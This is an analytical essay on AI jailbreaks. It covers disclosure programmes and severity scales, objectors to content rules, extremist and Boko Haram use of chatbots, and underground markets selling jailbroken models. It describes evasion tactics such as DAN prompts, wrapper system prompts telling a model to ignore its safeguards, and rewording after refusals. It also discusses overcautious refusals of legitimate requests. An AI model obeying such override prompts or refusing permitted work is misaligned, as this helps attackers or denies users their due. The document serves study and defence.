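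The people who found the jailbreak were professional researchers, and neither the directive nor the repair depended on why they had tested the model. The dispute was over how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, and Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act on a jailbreak.

### A severity scale and an open channel

Days after Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered it on 4 July. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work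 it takes to use, and how easily someone could get hold of it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the assessment stops at CJS-0. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find Log4Shell, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. The Amazon finding would probably also have rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Requiring this comparison is sensible, and outsiders with access to the models and the finding can repeat it, though a sceptic could say that Anthropic wrote its own side of the June argument into the scale.

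The scale also limits how far a provider can play down a result. Assessors may raise the level above the calculated score, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. The company's own staff can still give low scores at the start, which weakens this protection.

Part of the total score depends on how easily others could get the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on this measure, while a public one gets full marks. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but if a provider based its rewards on the total, a finder could increase the payment by leaking the method.

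Anthropic's new reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this because it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Hobbyists can claim public credit, which the biological bounty does not allow. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

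Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to government pressure over Fable rather than to the severity of the risks. The timing makes this plausible. Another possible reason is that disclosure has a longer history in computer security. Defenders there can use a published report to repair their own systems, but no similar repair can protect the public from a biological weapon.

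### The case for an independent clearinghouse

The open cyber programme is an exception. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google instead offers feedback buttons in its products. The pair tried these but found no way to describe a method and received no acknowledgement that anyone had read the report. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

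The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a company that records a danger creates evidence that it knew. This is conjecture, and outsiders would see much the same silence if the safety team were overworked. Either way, anyone who has found a dangerous jailbreak and cannot join a bounty has no safe place to send it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's second complaint is about NDAs, which they say leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak may warn other companies about it. They accept that a finder should not publish a working jailbreak before the provider has fixed it. Anthropic also forbids participants to disclose its test questions and details of its filters, which would help an attacker prepare. And a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. These are good reasons to withhold the exact method, perhaps for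 a long time, but they don't justify stopping a finder from warning the other company. For conventional security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explicitly asks researchers to report separately to every AI company affected.

They also object that providers grade reports about their own products. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Each company also uses its own rubric, so two companies could rate the same jailbreak very differently.

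In the short term, they ask each provider to publish its rubric, keep channels open all year, share data on jailbreaks with other companies, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. A finder would send it one report. Its staff would grade the jailbreak on a common scale, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards, the finder would receive public credit and a company-funded reward, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

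The model for a jailbreak reporting channel is the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if providers choose to respond.

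A clearinghouse would solve the problem of conflicting grades better than any single company could. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal, so its security would matter as much as its independence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are experienced at finding jailbreaks, and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so they know the problem directly but also have some stake in how the industry organises outside testing. Their short-term proposals have the advantage that a provider can adopt them alone.

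### Whether rewards keep jailbreaks out of circulation

Bounties clearly produce reports. Providers also hope bounties will draw people away from posting jailbreaks or selling them on the black market, but there is much less evidence that they do. One of Anthropic's stated aims for its biological programme is to encourage people to use one legitimate channel to report jailbreaks that are already public. Such reports are useful but come too late to keep the methods private.

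Prize money can change what people work on. HackAPrompt's practice page loaded GPT-3 by default, but contestants sent it only about a tenth of their practice prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to a double score for beating ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best attack on a third model, Flan, although some contestants also found Flan easier to beat. The contestants had already chosen to enter a contest, so the result doesn't show that a prize would change the plans of someone who intended to post or sell a jailbreak.

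The payments so far look too small to attract people who jailbreak mainly for money. The $95,000 from Anthropic's private test was about $20 per estimated hour of work, and many participants must have earned little or nothing. Curiosity, reputation and the chance of a large prize probably attracted more of them than the expected pay did. For such people, the terms may matter as much as the reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the subject but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". They also say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Pliny the Liberator, a prominent jailbreaker, refused to take part in Anthropic's public challenge. It is unclear from these examples how many people stay away.

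Companies with established bounties have some of the data needed to study how rewards affect reporting. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses Google's internal records of its bounty programmes, which paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. Such records can show whether higher rewards bring more or better reports, but not whether those reports would otherwise have gone to a buyer. The study also leaves out exploit brokers, the firms that trade in such flaws.

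To test whether rewards draw people away from publishing jailbreaks, a researcher would need dated records of private reports, public posts and black-market offers for the same model, before and after a change in the reward. OpenAI made such a change on 9 July 2026, when it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and left the programme for that model open until 27 July. If rewards have this effect, private reports should have risen over those weeks and public jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 should have fallen. With so few universal jailbreaks and less than three weeks of data, chance could easily hide the effect. OpenAI also added GPT-5.6 to the programme at the same time, which may have drawn attention away from the older model.

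A provider could run a stronger test by choosing at random among qualified applicants when it has more than it can accept. It could then compare how often accepted and rejected applicants later published jailbreaks. The NDA would complicate the result, because accepted participants might stay silent only to avoid breaking a contract. The provider could separate the effect of the money from that of the contract by offering some participants the same reward but letting them publish once it has fixed the flaw. Sales of jailbreaks would remain the hardest outcome to measure, since neither sellers nor buyers have any reason to report them.

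## People who object to the provider's rules

A bounty has little appeal for someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong, because it pays people to help enforce that rule. Objectors want different things. Principled objectors reject content rules in general and want providers to drop most of them. Frustrated users accept that a chatbot needs rules but think it has refused them something legitimate, such as a sex scene for a novel, a reading of an X-ray or help with a security flaw. Extremists need forbidden output, such as racist propaganda or advice on explosives, for a cause.

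### The case against filters

The best-known principled objector is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker also called Pliny the Prompter. Pliny posted a jailbreak of GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024. In an interview with VentureBeat (2024), Pliny called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and hoped that jailbreaks would make people aware of what AI could really do. Pliny argued that removing the restrictions would serve transparency and freedom of information, and might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny also thought filters blocked useful things, including humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. The GPT-4o jailbreak got the model to write explicit lyrics, but also to attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray.

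Pliny returned to the argument on *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, with John V, a fellow jailbreaker. In their sympathetic episode notes, the hosts describe guardrails as "security theater" that weakens models without making anyone safer. Both guests think locking down a commercial model is futile when open-source models are close behind, and they believe real safety work happens in the physical world.

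The argument that filters are futile is right only if they are meant to stop everyone. In 2024 Pliny said that no provider had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to revive one. The best-defended models have since become much harder to break, though not impossible, so their filters do stop most people and slow down the rest.

The argument about open-source models is strongest for information that those models already give out. It is weaker for abilities that only the leading models have, since even a few months' delay before open-source models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. The argument about physical obstacles works for chemical weapons, because someone who wants to make one still has to obtain the chemicals, and the authorities can watch for that. It doesn't work for propaganda or a working exploit, because the output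 is itself harmful and there may be no later point at which to intervene.

Pliny also defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that filters are pointless. The two views may be compatible, because Pliny and John V say in the podcast that they want security "at the system layer", which presumably means limiting what an AI system can reach and do instead of training the model to refuse. That is sensible advice for a company whose chatbot can open its payroll records. But if a chatbot only answers questions, its answers are the only thing to control, so the advice doesn't help much.

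Pliny leads BT6, a collective of 28 hackers who vet new members for skill and integrity. The group turns down work if it cannot publish the resulting data, and this was one reason Pliny sat out Anthropic's public challenge. The others were bugs in the interface, errors by the system that judged the answers, and targets that Pliny thought had shifted. Latent Space gives only Pliny's side of the dispute. A better-run contest would remove the practical complaints but not the demand for open data, which is a matter of principle. A provider might partly satisfy that demand by publishing attacks after fixing the flaws they used.

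Pliny clearly acts on principle, but has other motives too. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny told VentureBeat, and described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over well-funded researchers. Pliny was also doing paid contract work at the time, some of it red teaming. If OpenAI dropped half its rules, a person like this would have less to complain about but could still enjoy breaking the rest.

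David McCarthy, who is associated with a Discord server of almost 9,000 members, objects to the rules because he distrusts the providers. Someone who distrusts a company can agree that some information is dangerous and still not want that company to decide which. Looser rules would not answer this objection, but published rules and outside audits might reduce it. The size of that server, or of the 40,000-member Discord community that John V co-founded, is a poor guide to how many people share the founders' or organisers' views, because anyone can join just to pick up methods.

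DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a family of jailbreaks that spread on Reddit from December 2022. Some of its users distrusted ChatGPT, complaining that it favoured the political left, and wanted to see what it would say without its restrictions. Their complaint deserved an answer, but DAN was a bad way to test it because the prompt told the model to behave like an AI without rules. A provocative reply mainly showed that the model had followed that instruction.

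OpenAI has since addressed political bias in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example from the October 2026 version in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give a balanced account, not one slanted to suit the user. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), people can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one.

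### Severe harm, law and taste

Providers can justify some of their rules against Pliny's objections much better than others, because the reasons for the rules differ. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its new Model Spec embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Mowshowitz reviews that version's content tiers in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The prohibited tier contained only sexual material involving minors, as Wilkins notes in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. OpenAI restricted some other kinds of content and allowed sensitive material in suitable contexts. A separate rule covered compliance with the law.

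A provider can justify wrongly refusing many requests about biological and chemical weapons, because helping one attacker succeed could kill a great many people. That reasoning wouldn't justify wrongly refusing to write a limerick.

The ban on sexual material involving children is based on both harm and law. Other legal grounds vary by country and even by medium. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to check users' ages for visual pornography but not for written erotica, according to El Español's *El 'Modo adulto' de ChatGPT no podrá generar pornografía* (2026). OpenAI's planned "adult mode" was going to be text only, so that requirement would not have applied to it.

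Reputation and taste explain many of the other rules, including limits on crude humour and on erotica for adults. OpenAI has conceded part of the objectors' argument. In February 2025 it described its looser rules on sexual and violent content as a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). That October, after the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation criticised its plans for erotica, Sam Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes his tone as defiant.

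Hateful content is harder to classify. Much racist propaganda is legal in the United States but illegal in Germany, and its harm builds up over thousands of posts, so no single output looks catastrophic. A provider may have good reasons to refuse it, but they differ from the reasons for refusing to explain how to make nerve gas.

Users rarely learn which kind of rule triggered a refusal. A chatbot may turn down a dirty joke and a bomb recipe in nearly the same words. People whose requests are mostly refused for trivial reasons may conclude that all refusals are trivial. This probably helps principled objectors win sympathy they would not get by defending the bomb recipe.

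### Adult fiction and other disputed refusals

The longest-running dispute over legitimate use is about sex. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

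Part of the trouble was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. They also struggled to loosen the limits without allowing scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. The age-prediction system wrongly classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. El Español, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports about 100 million weekly users under 18. At that error rate, the system would have let in about 12 million of them.

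Investors were also nervous. xAI's chatbot Grok had produced illegal sexual images of children, and even after xAI issued a patch, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) describes technology companies retreating more widely from adult content because of legal, safety and reputational risks. OpenAI also had a serious worry about children, though a novelist might see the remaining restriction as prudishness.

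The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's existing limits still applied to people who asked for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Infobae lists no changes on sexual content in the October Model Spec. OpenAI has accepted in principle since early 2025 that its models may write erotica in some contexts, but it has not offered adults a dependable way to get it, and some of them turn to paid services instead.

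A post on OpenAI's user forum, titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, shows this irritation. The user who wrote it had asked ChatGPT about the coming adult mode, and the chatbot replied that it would never allow explicit content, which contradicted Altman's announcement. A chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's plans, so the reply proves little about OpenAI's policy, but it shows how a user can come to feel that the company has broken a promise.

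The gap between a provider's rules and its model's behaviour also makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. If the Spec permits a love scene but an overcautious model refuses to write it, a user who rewords the request until the model complies has broken no rule. An account monitor that counts repeated attempts after a refusal may still flag that user.

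Medical and security questions cause similar disputes, but in these cases a wrongful refusal can itself cause harm. A patient who cannot get an X-ray explained may go without advice, and a programmer who cannot get help with a security flaw may leave it unfixed. The security specialists who protested against the suspension of Claude Fable 5 were concerned about this kind of security work.

No existing measure of wrongful refusals shows how often real users meet them, which is the number a provider most needs. XSTest, for example, uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Tests like this are useful for comparing models, but their questions are deliberately tricky, so the scores do not represent ordinary use.

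Data from real use have the opposite weakness. Nearly two in five regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had met a refusal, but the survey did not establish how many of those refusals were mistaken. Anthropic's figures for its filters also count correct and mistaken blocks together. To find the share of mistaken refusals, someone has to take a random sample of real ones and decide which requests were legitimate, and people disagree about that. A provider could at least ask outsiders with different views to label the same sample, then publish how often they agreed.

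### Far-right users

The fullest study of extremists who jailbreak for propaganda is *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in the Netherlands. Molas and Lopes followed dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit. They collected more than 100 posts published between late 2023 and the summer of 2024, along with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They then selected 337 messages, comments and images that mentioned AI, appeared to come from it or gave advice on using it.

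Molas and Lopes did this by hand because automated tools misread irony and coded language, so their findings rely on their own judgement of what people meant. They also searched for the term "AI", which would miss people who used AI tools without discussing them. Many of their examples concern image generators such as Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, so the study is less informative about chatbots.

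Users in these groups worked together on jailbreaks. People asked which tool would make a certain image, and others tested requests and reported back. Banned users described what they had asked for and how long the ban lasted, which showed others where the limits were. Some users asked other people to make content for them, so a ban did not necessarily stop them from getting it.

They aimed to make extreme ideas seem normal by flooding popular sites with them, often as jokes. Much of what they made was hateful but lawful. Molas and Lopes point out that the European Union's regulation on terrorist content does not cover such borderline material.

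There was also a little paid work. Molas and Lopes found prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work, and calculated that a full-time producer could earn up to $2,400 a day. That figure assumes a new customer every five minutes for eight hours, and nothing in their data suggests that much demand.

The study's most useful finding for defenders is that enforcement hindered these groups. Users complained about refusals and bans, and said that older methods had stopped working, though one still offered a way round Bing's filter that took five to ten tries. Molas and Lopes conclude that terms of service were relatively successful in disrupting the groups. The complaints show inconvenience, but the study did not measure whether the groups produced less propaganda as a result.

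Some of the evidence also has simpler explanations. One user complained that a music generator had ignored the lyrics of a hateful song and produced only 32 seconds of it. Molas and Lopes think the tool probably detected extremist lyrics and changed them by design. But the length could just as easily have been an ordinary product limit, and music generators can get harmless lyrics wrong too.

Blocked users often moved to a tool with weaker safeguards, made what they wanted and returned to a mainstream site to post it. A provider that refuses to make propaganda prevents its product from being used for that work and may slow the work down, but it cannot control what people see on X.

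### The source of the Boko Haram reports

In July 2026 newspapers began reporting that Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, had used commercial chatbots to improve its bombs and plan attacks. Nigeria's ThisDay carried the story on 12 July, citing the New York Times (Aleke, 2026), and American, British and Greek outlets published accounts over the next two months. The main claims in these reports come from a single study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published on 10 July, so the reports are not independent evidence for those claims.

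Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured weapons, design explosives and review attacks that had gone wrong.

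How this use is organised matters more to a defender than any single request. Operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, including in how to jailbreak. They also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Both factions then set up specialist AI units that managed accounts on several services and passed answers to commanders. If a system refused a request, trained users tried to get round the refusal or asked their trainers for help. They changed accounts when one became risky, and often disguised their requests as legitimate projects.

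Some requests would have looked harmless on any platform. After a trench stopped an attack on a military base, fighters asked how to modify motorcycles to jump over the trench. A stunt rider could ask the same question, and no sensible content rule would forbid an answer. A provider could hope to detect such use only from the account's other activity.

The study is limited because the former members were recalling events that nobody could easily check, and they may have exaggerated or played down their own part. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and did not claim that it had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes the report's claim that several improvements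 together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. That claim is best read as an interpretation of the testimony, since the study did not test it.

Most of the use dates from 2024, and AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved a good deal since then. That is plausible, and the study did not test current models. ASIS International is sceptical and cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The figure is worrying, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts resembled the motorcycle question. OpenAI also told the newspaper that such use broke its policies, though this would not have deterred the people doing it.

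Some separate evidence suggests that supporters of Islamic State exchange jailbreaks. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism got into an online forum where members taught one another to evade safeguards, according to material that Al Jazeera obtained and Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* summarises. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* repeats a common criticism that claims about AI and terrorism often rest more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Juelich's interviews partly address this criticism by making it credible that an armed group organised itself to get past safeguards, but 27 people from one conflict cannot show how common this is.

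### Concessions and their limits

The most direct concession is to narrow a rule based on taste. OpenAI did this for written erotica and violence in 2025, and its October 2026 update continues in the same general direction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand people's intentions and values and use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. The new text also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. This should help a frustrated user whose harmless request resembles a bad one, if OpenAI can train its models to behave this way.

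The new version of OpenAI's rules gives very little to people who object on principle to a company holding this power. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the outer limits. Developers work within those limits, and users work within whatever the developers allow. If OpenAI uses its power with better judgement, that will matter little to these objectors. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its red lines unchanged.

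A provider can also replace a flat refusal with a partial answer. Since GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give the safe part of an answer where they can, an approach it calls safe completion. A patient might learn what doctors look for in an X-ray without getting a diagnosis, and that may be enough. A novelist who wanted the explicit part of a scene will be no happier with a version that omits it. The model should say what it has left out, because people may otherwise mistake a deliberate omission for poor quality and keep trying. Partial answers also carry some risk with organised extremists, who can question several chatbots and combine the answers.

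Explaining a refusal is easier than changing a rule. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings for people who try to get sexual material involving children. The warnings explain the harm and direct people to specialist support. ChatGPT also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, as Kumari describes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. After repeated attempts, OpenAI may close the account and report the user to the police. Abuse-prevention organisations helped to design the messages, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), but neither report gives results. OpenAI could test the warnings by comparing how often people try again after a warning and after a plain refusal.

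In ordinary disputes, explaining a refusal could help frustrated users decide whether to rephrase, prove their age or give up. It could also help extremists, since the far-right users in Molas and Lopes's study learned from the details of one another's bans. A provider can reduce this problem by naming the rule and the reason for it without revealing which words or signals set off the filter.

Age checks are useful only where age is the real issue. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 above its other goals and use software to estimate users' ages from their conversations, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Separating teenagers from adults could let a provider relax the rules for adults, but software that guesses ages will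 mistake some adults for minors and refuse them things they are entitled to. An identity document would be more reliable, but the people who most distrust providers are the least likely to hand one over.

Verified access is probably the best solution for professionals whose requests are wrongly refused. Anthropic's programmes let organisations apply for looser restrictions on security work, and a hospital could in principle get similar treatment for medical questions. Such programmes favour people with an employer to vouch for them. A self-taught researcher who looks for bugs at weekends may have a legitimate purpose but no way to prove it, and fiction writers have no professional licence. The provider also has to monitor approved accounts, because thieves will want those accounts more than ordinary ones.

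Molas and Lopes recommend identity checks and payment requirements to keep out extremists. Some of the people they studied feared losing free access, and may have been unwilling to link a credit card to what they made. Such requirements could well deter someone who makes racist pictures for fun. But Boko Haram's units had paid subscriptions and outside contacts who helped them set up accounts, so payment is not a reliable sign of good faith.

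None of these sources measures whether looser rules reduce jailbreaking. OpenAI relaxed its rules on erotica in February 2025, and it could look for an effect in its records from that time by comparing attempts to get erotica with attempts to get content whose rules had not changed. The comparison would be imperfect because publicity about the new policy may have attracted people who wanted erotica, and the models still refused some of what the policy allowed. If OpenAI ever launches its adult mode, it could run a more reliable test by giving access first to a random group of verified adults and comparing how often they and the other verified adults try to get around refusals.

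Until someone does this, the case for concessions rests on what people say they want. Frustrated users want a particular output, and once they get it they have no further reason to jailbreak for that purpose. Principled objectors want to end, or at least expose, the provider's control over content. A provider can't give up that control and still refuse to help with weapons, but publishing its rules and data may make these objectors less hostile. The extremists in these studies want the output that the strictest rules exist to prevent, so conceding to them would contribute to the harm.

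Concessions to frustrated users could still make extremists easier to find. Suppose 1,000 users repeatedly try to get round refusals, and ten of them are extremists. Staff who investigate one of these users at random have a 1% chance of finding an extremist. If a better rule on fiction satisfies 800 of the others, the ten extremists are among the remaining 200 users, and the chance rises to 5%. These numbers are invented, and real staff would not choose users at random, but any change that stops harmless users from trying to get round refusals leaves staff fewer users to check.

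## People who pay for unrestricted access and people who sell it

Some people who want forbidden output pay for access instead of learning to jailbreak a model. They usually buy it on a website or through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Sellers mostly advertise to criminals, but some customers want sexual role-play. Some sellers have no product to deliver.

### Four roles in the market

Finding a jailbreak that works takes expertise with language models more than expertise in hacking. The finder can sell the method, build a product on it or work for somebody else. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a rise since January 2026 in forum posts by people who want to hire or partner with AI specialists, including advertisements for prompt engineers. Finding jailbreaks also seems to be getting harder. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* describes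 forum users asking for jailbreaks of Claude and others replying that the easy public ones had gone, and that new ones were costly to develop because the accounts eventually got closed. A working jailbreak of a well-defended model should therefore be worth more than before, though neither company gives a price for one.

Resellers sell subscriptions to jailbroken models. A wrapper service needs a web page or a Telegram bot, a way to take payment, often in cryptocurrency, and access to a provider's model, so an ordinary web developer could build one. Resellers keep the difference between what customers pay and what the provider charges. Some avoid the provider's charges by using stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, as the Storm-2139 network did.

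Buyers get answers without learning to jailbreak and without risking an account in their own name. They need very little skill to use the service, but using the output takes more work. A fraudster who buys a scam email, for example, still has to find people to send it to and a way to collect their money.

A criminal who jailbreaks a model directly has to find the jailbreak as well as commit the crime. They don't have to pay or trust a seller, and they can choose the most capable model available. But the provider can see the whole conversation and close the account.

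One person can move between these roles quickly. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows someone called Trim, who joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026 and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim said the aim was to earn a reputation, and told readers where to buy black-market Claude keys for $4. On 21 June, Trim returned with a tool that used the model to scan websites for security flaws.

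Trim was giving the first 50 testers free access to the tool and looking for partners to make money from it. Maor calls it a commercially deployed platform, but there is evidence of a launch and none of sales. Maor is also alarmed that Trim used a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so the leak may have revealed very little. The case is more useful as a warning about free sharing. In March, Trim was giving jailbreaks away for credit, much as challenge-seekers do, and the main sign of a different motive was a remark that Trim's income depended on these methods.

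### The market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic study of the trade. The team, from Indiana University Bloomington, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords related to language models. The search covered November 2022 to October 2023 and produced 13,353 listings. The team filtered them with GPT-4, then checked the remaining text and images by hand. Only 25 listings, on five of the nine sites, offered a malicious AI service. They advertised 14 services from 11 vendors, and one vendor posted 11 of the 25.

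The first listing, for a service called CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023. The number rose from two to 12 during July and August. Growth was fast but from a tiny base, and such listings made up only about one in 530 of those the search turned up.

Most of the services charged by the month, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. Evil-GPT charged a one-time fee of $10, and WolfGPT charged $150. FreedomGPT cost 10 cents a message ($10 for 100), and DarkGPT cost about 1.6 cents ($0.78 for 50). Lin and colleagues note that a conventional computer worm on the same market cost $399, about twice as much as a month of the most expensive service. The two products aren't really comparable, because the worm was a finished program and a chatbot's customer still has to turn its answers into one.

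The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. It classed three of the nine as relying on jailbreak prompts, five as using uncensored models and one as using a censored model. "Uncensored" means only that a model produces harmful content without filtering, whoever runs it. The source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT called older OpenAI models, and DarkGPT's chat page named one of them. EscapeGPT's network traffic contained references to GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak. Of the five "uncensored" services, only FreedomGPT showed clear signs of using an open-weight model with its restrictions removed.

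The early market therefore depended on OpenAI more than the classification suggests. When OpenAI retired two of its older models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. As far as the study shows, the retirement had nothing to do with crime. Two other services disappeared when their websites closed, so by March only four of the nine were still usable. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still up, so a count of advertisements would have shown almost no change.

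Paid services also competed with free ones. Poe and FlowGPT are legitimate sites where people can publish customised chatbots. Lin and colleagues found 198 projects on them that produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for 100 popular ordinary projects. The counts do not show what people used the projects for, so they cannot separate curious visitors from criminals.

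The study's best evidence about income concerns WormGPT, the most famous of these services. Two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged nearly $1,000, far more than a month's subscription, and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged about $27, less than the price of a month. These sums are hard to convert into a number of customers, but there can't have been many.

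The payments also don't show that customers received anything. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and never got access. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) says that WormGPT shut down on 8 August 2023, the day the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator. The last payment came five weeks later, so some people were presumably paying for a service that no longer existed, or paying an imitator using its name.

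### WormGPT's successors and Xanthorox

The original WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Later tools sold under the same name have little else in common with it. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two that sellers had advertised on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. Both worked through Telegram bots and wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request.

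Simonovich then jailbroke the two bots to find out which models they used. The newer one identified itself as Grok, and its system prompt contained instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. The older one's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and the bot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Chatbots can be wrong about their own identity, so the leaked instructions are better evidence than the bots' answers. Within days, the seller of the Grok version added an instruction not to reveal the system prompt.

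The two services look alike to customers, but the second may be harder to shut down. Simonovich concluded that the first used xAI's own interface, so xAI could cut it off. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so the second seller may have been running a private copy, in which case Mistral AI had no account to close.

According to Simonovich's report, the 2023 WormGPT cost about €550 a year, or up to €5,000 for a private installation. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* gives the same prices and reports Simonovich's suggestion that people who pay so much probably want to make money from crime. But the prices are weak evidence of who was using the two later bots. One of these had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, who did not necessarily pay for the bot.

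Xanthorox was more ambitious. Its developer announced it in October 2024, charged $300 a month in cryptocurrency and said it ran on private servers without relying on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it on tasks a criminal might want done. It wrote malicious code that they judged effective and easy to adapt, but it could not search the internet and knew nothing about fairly recent software flaws.

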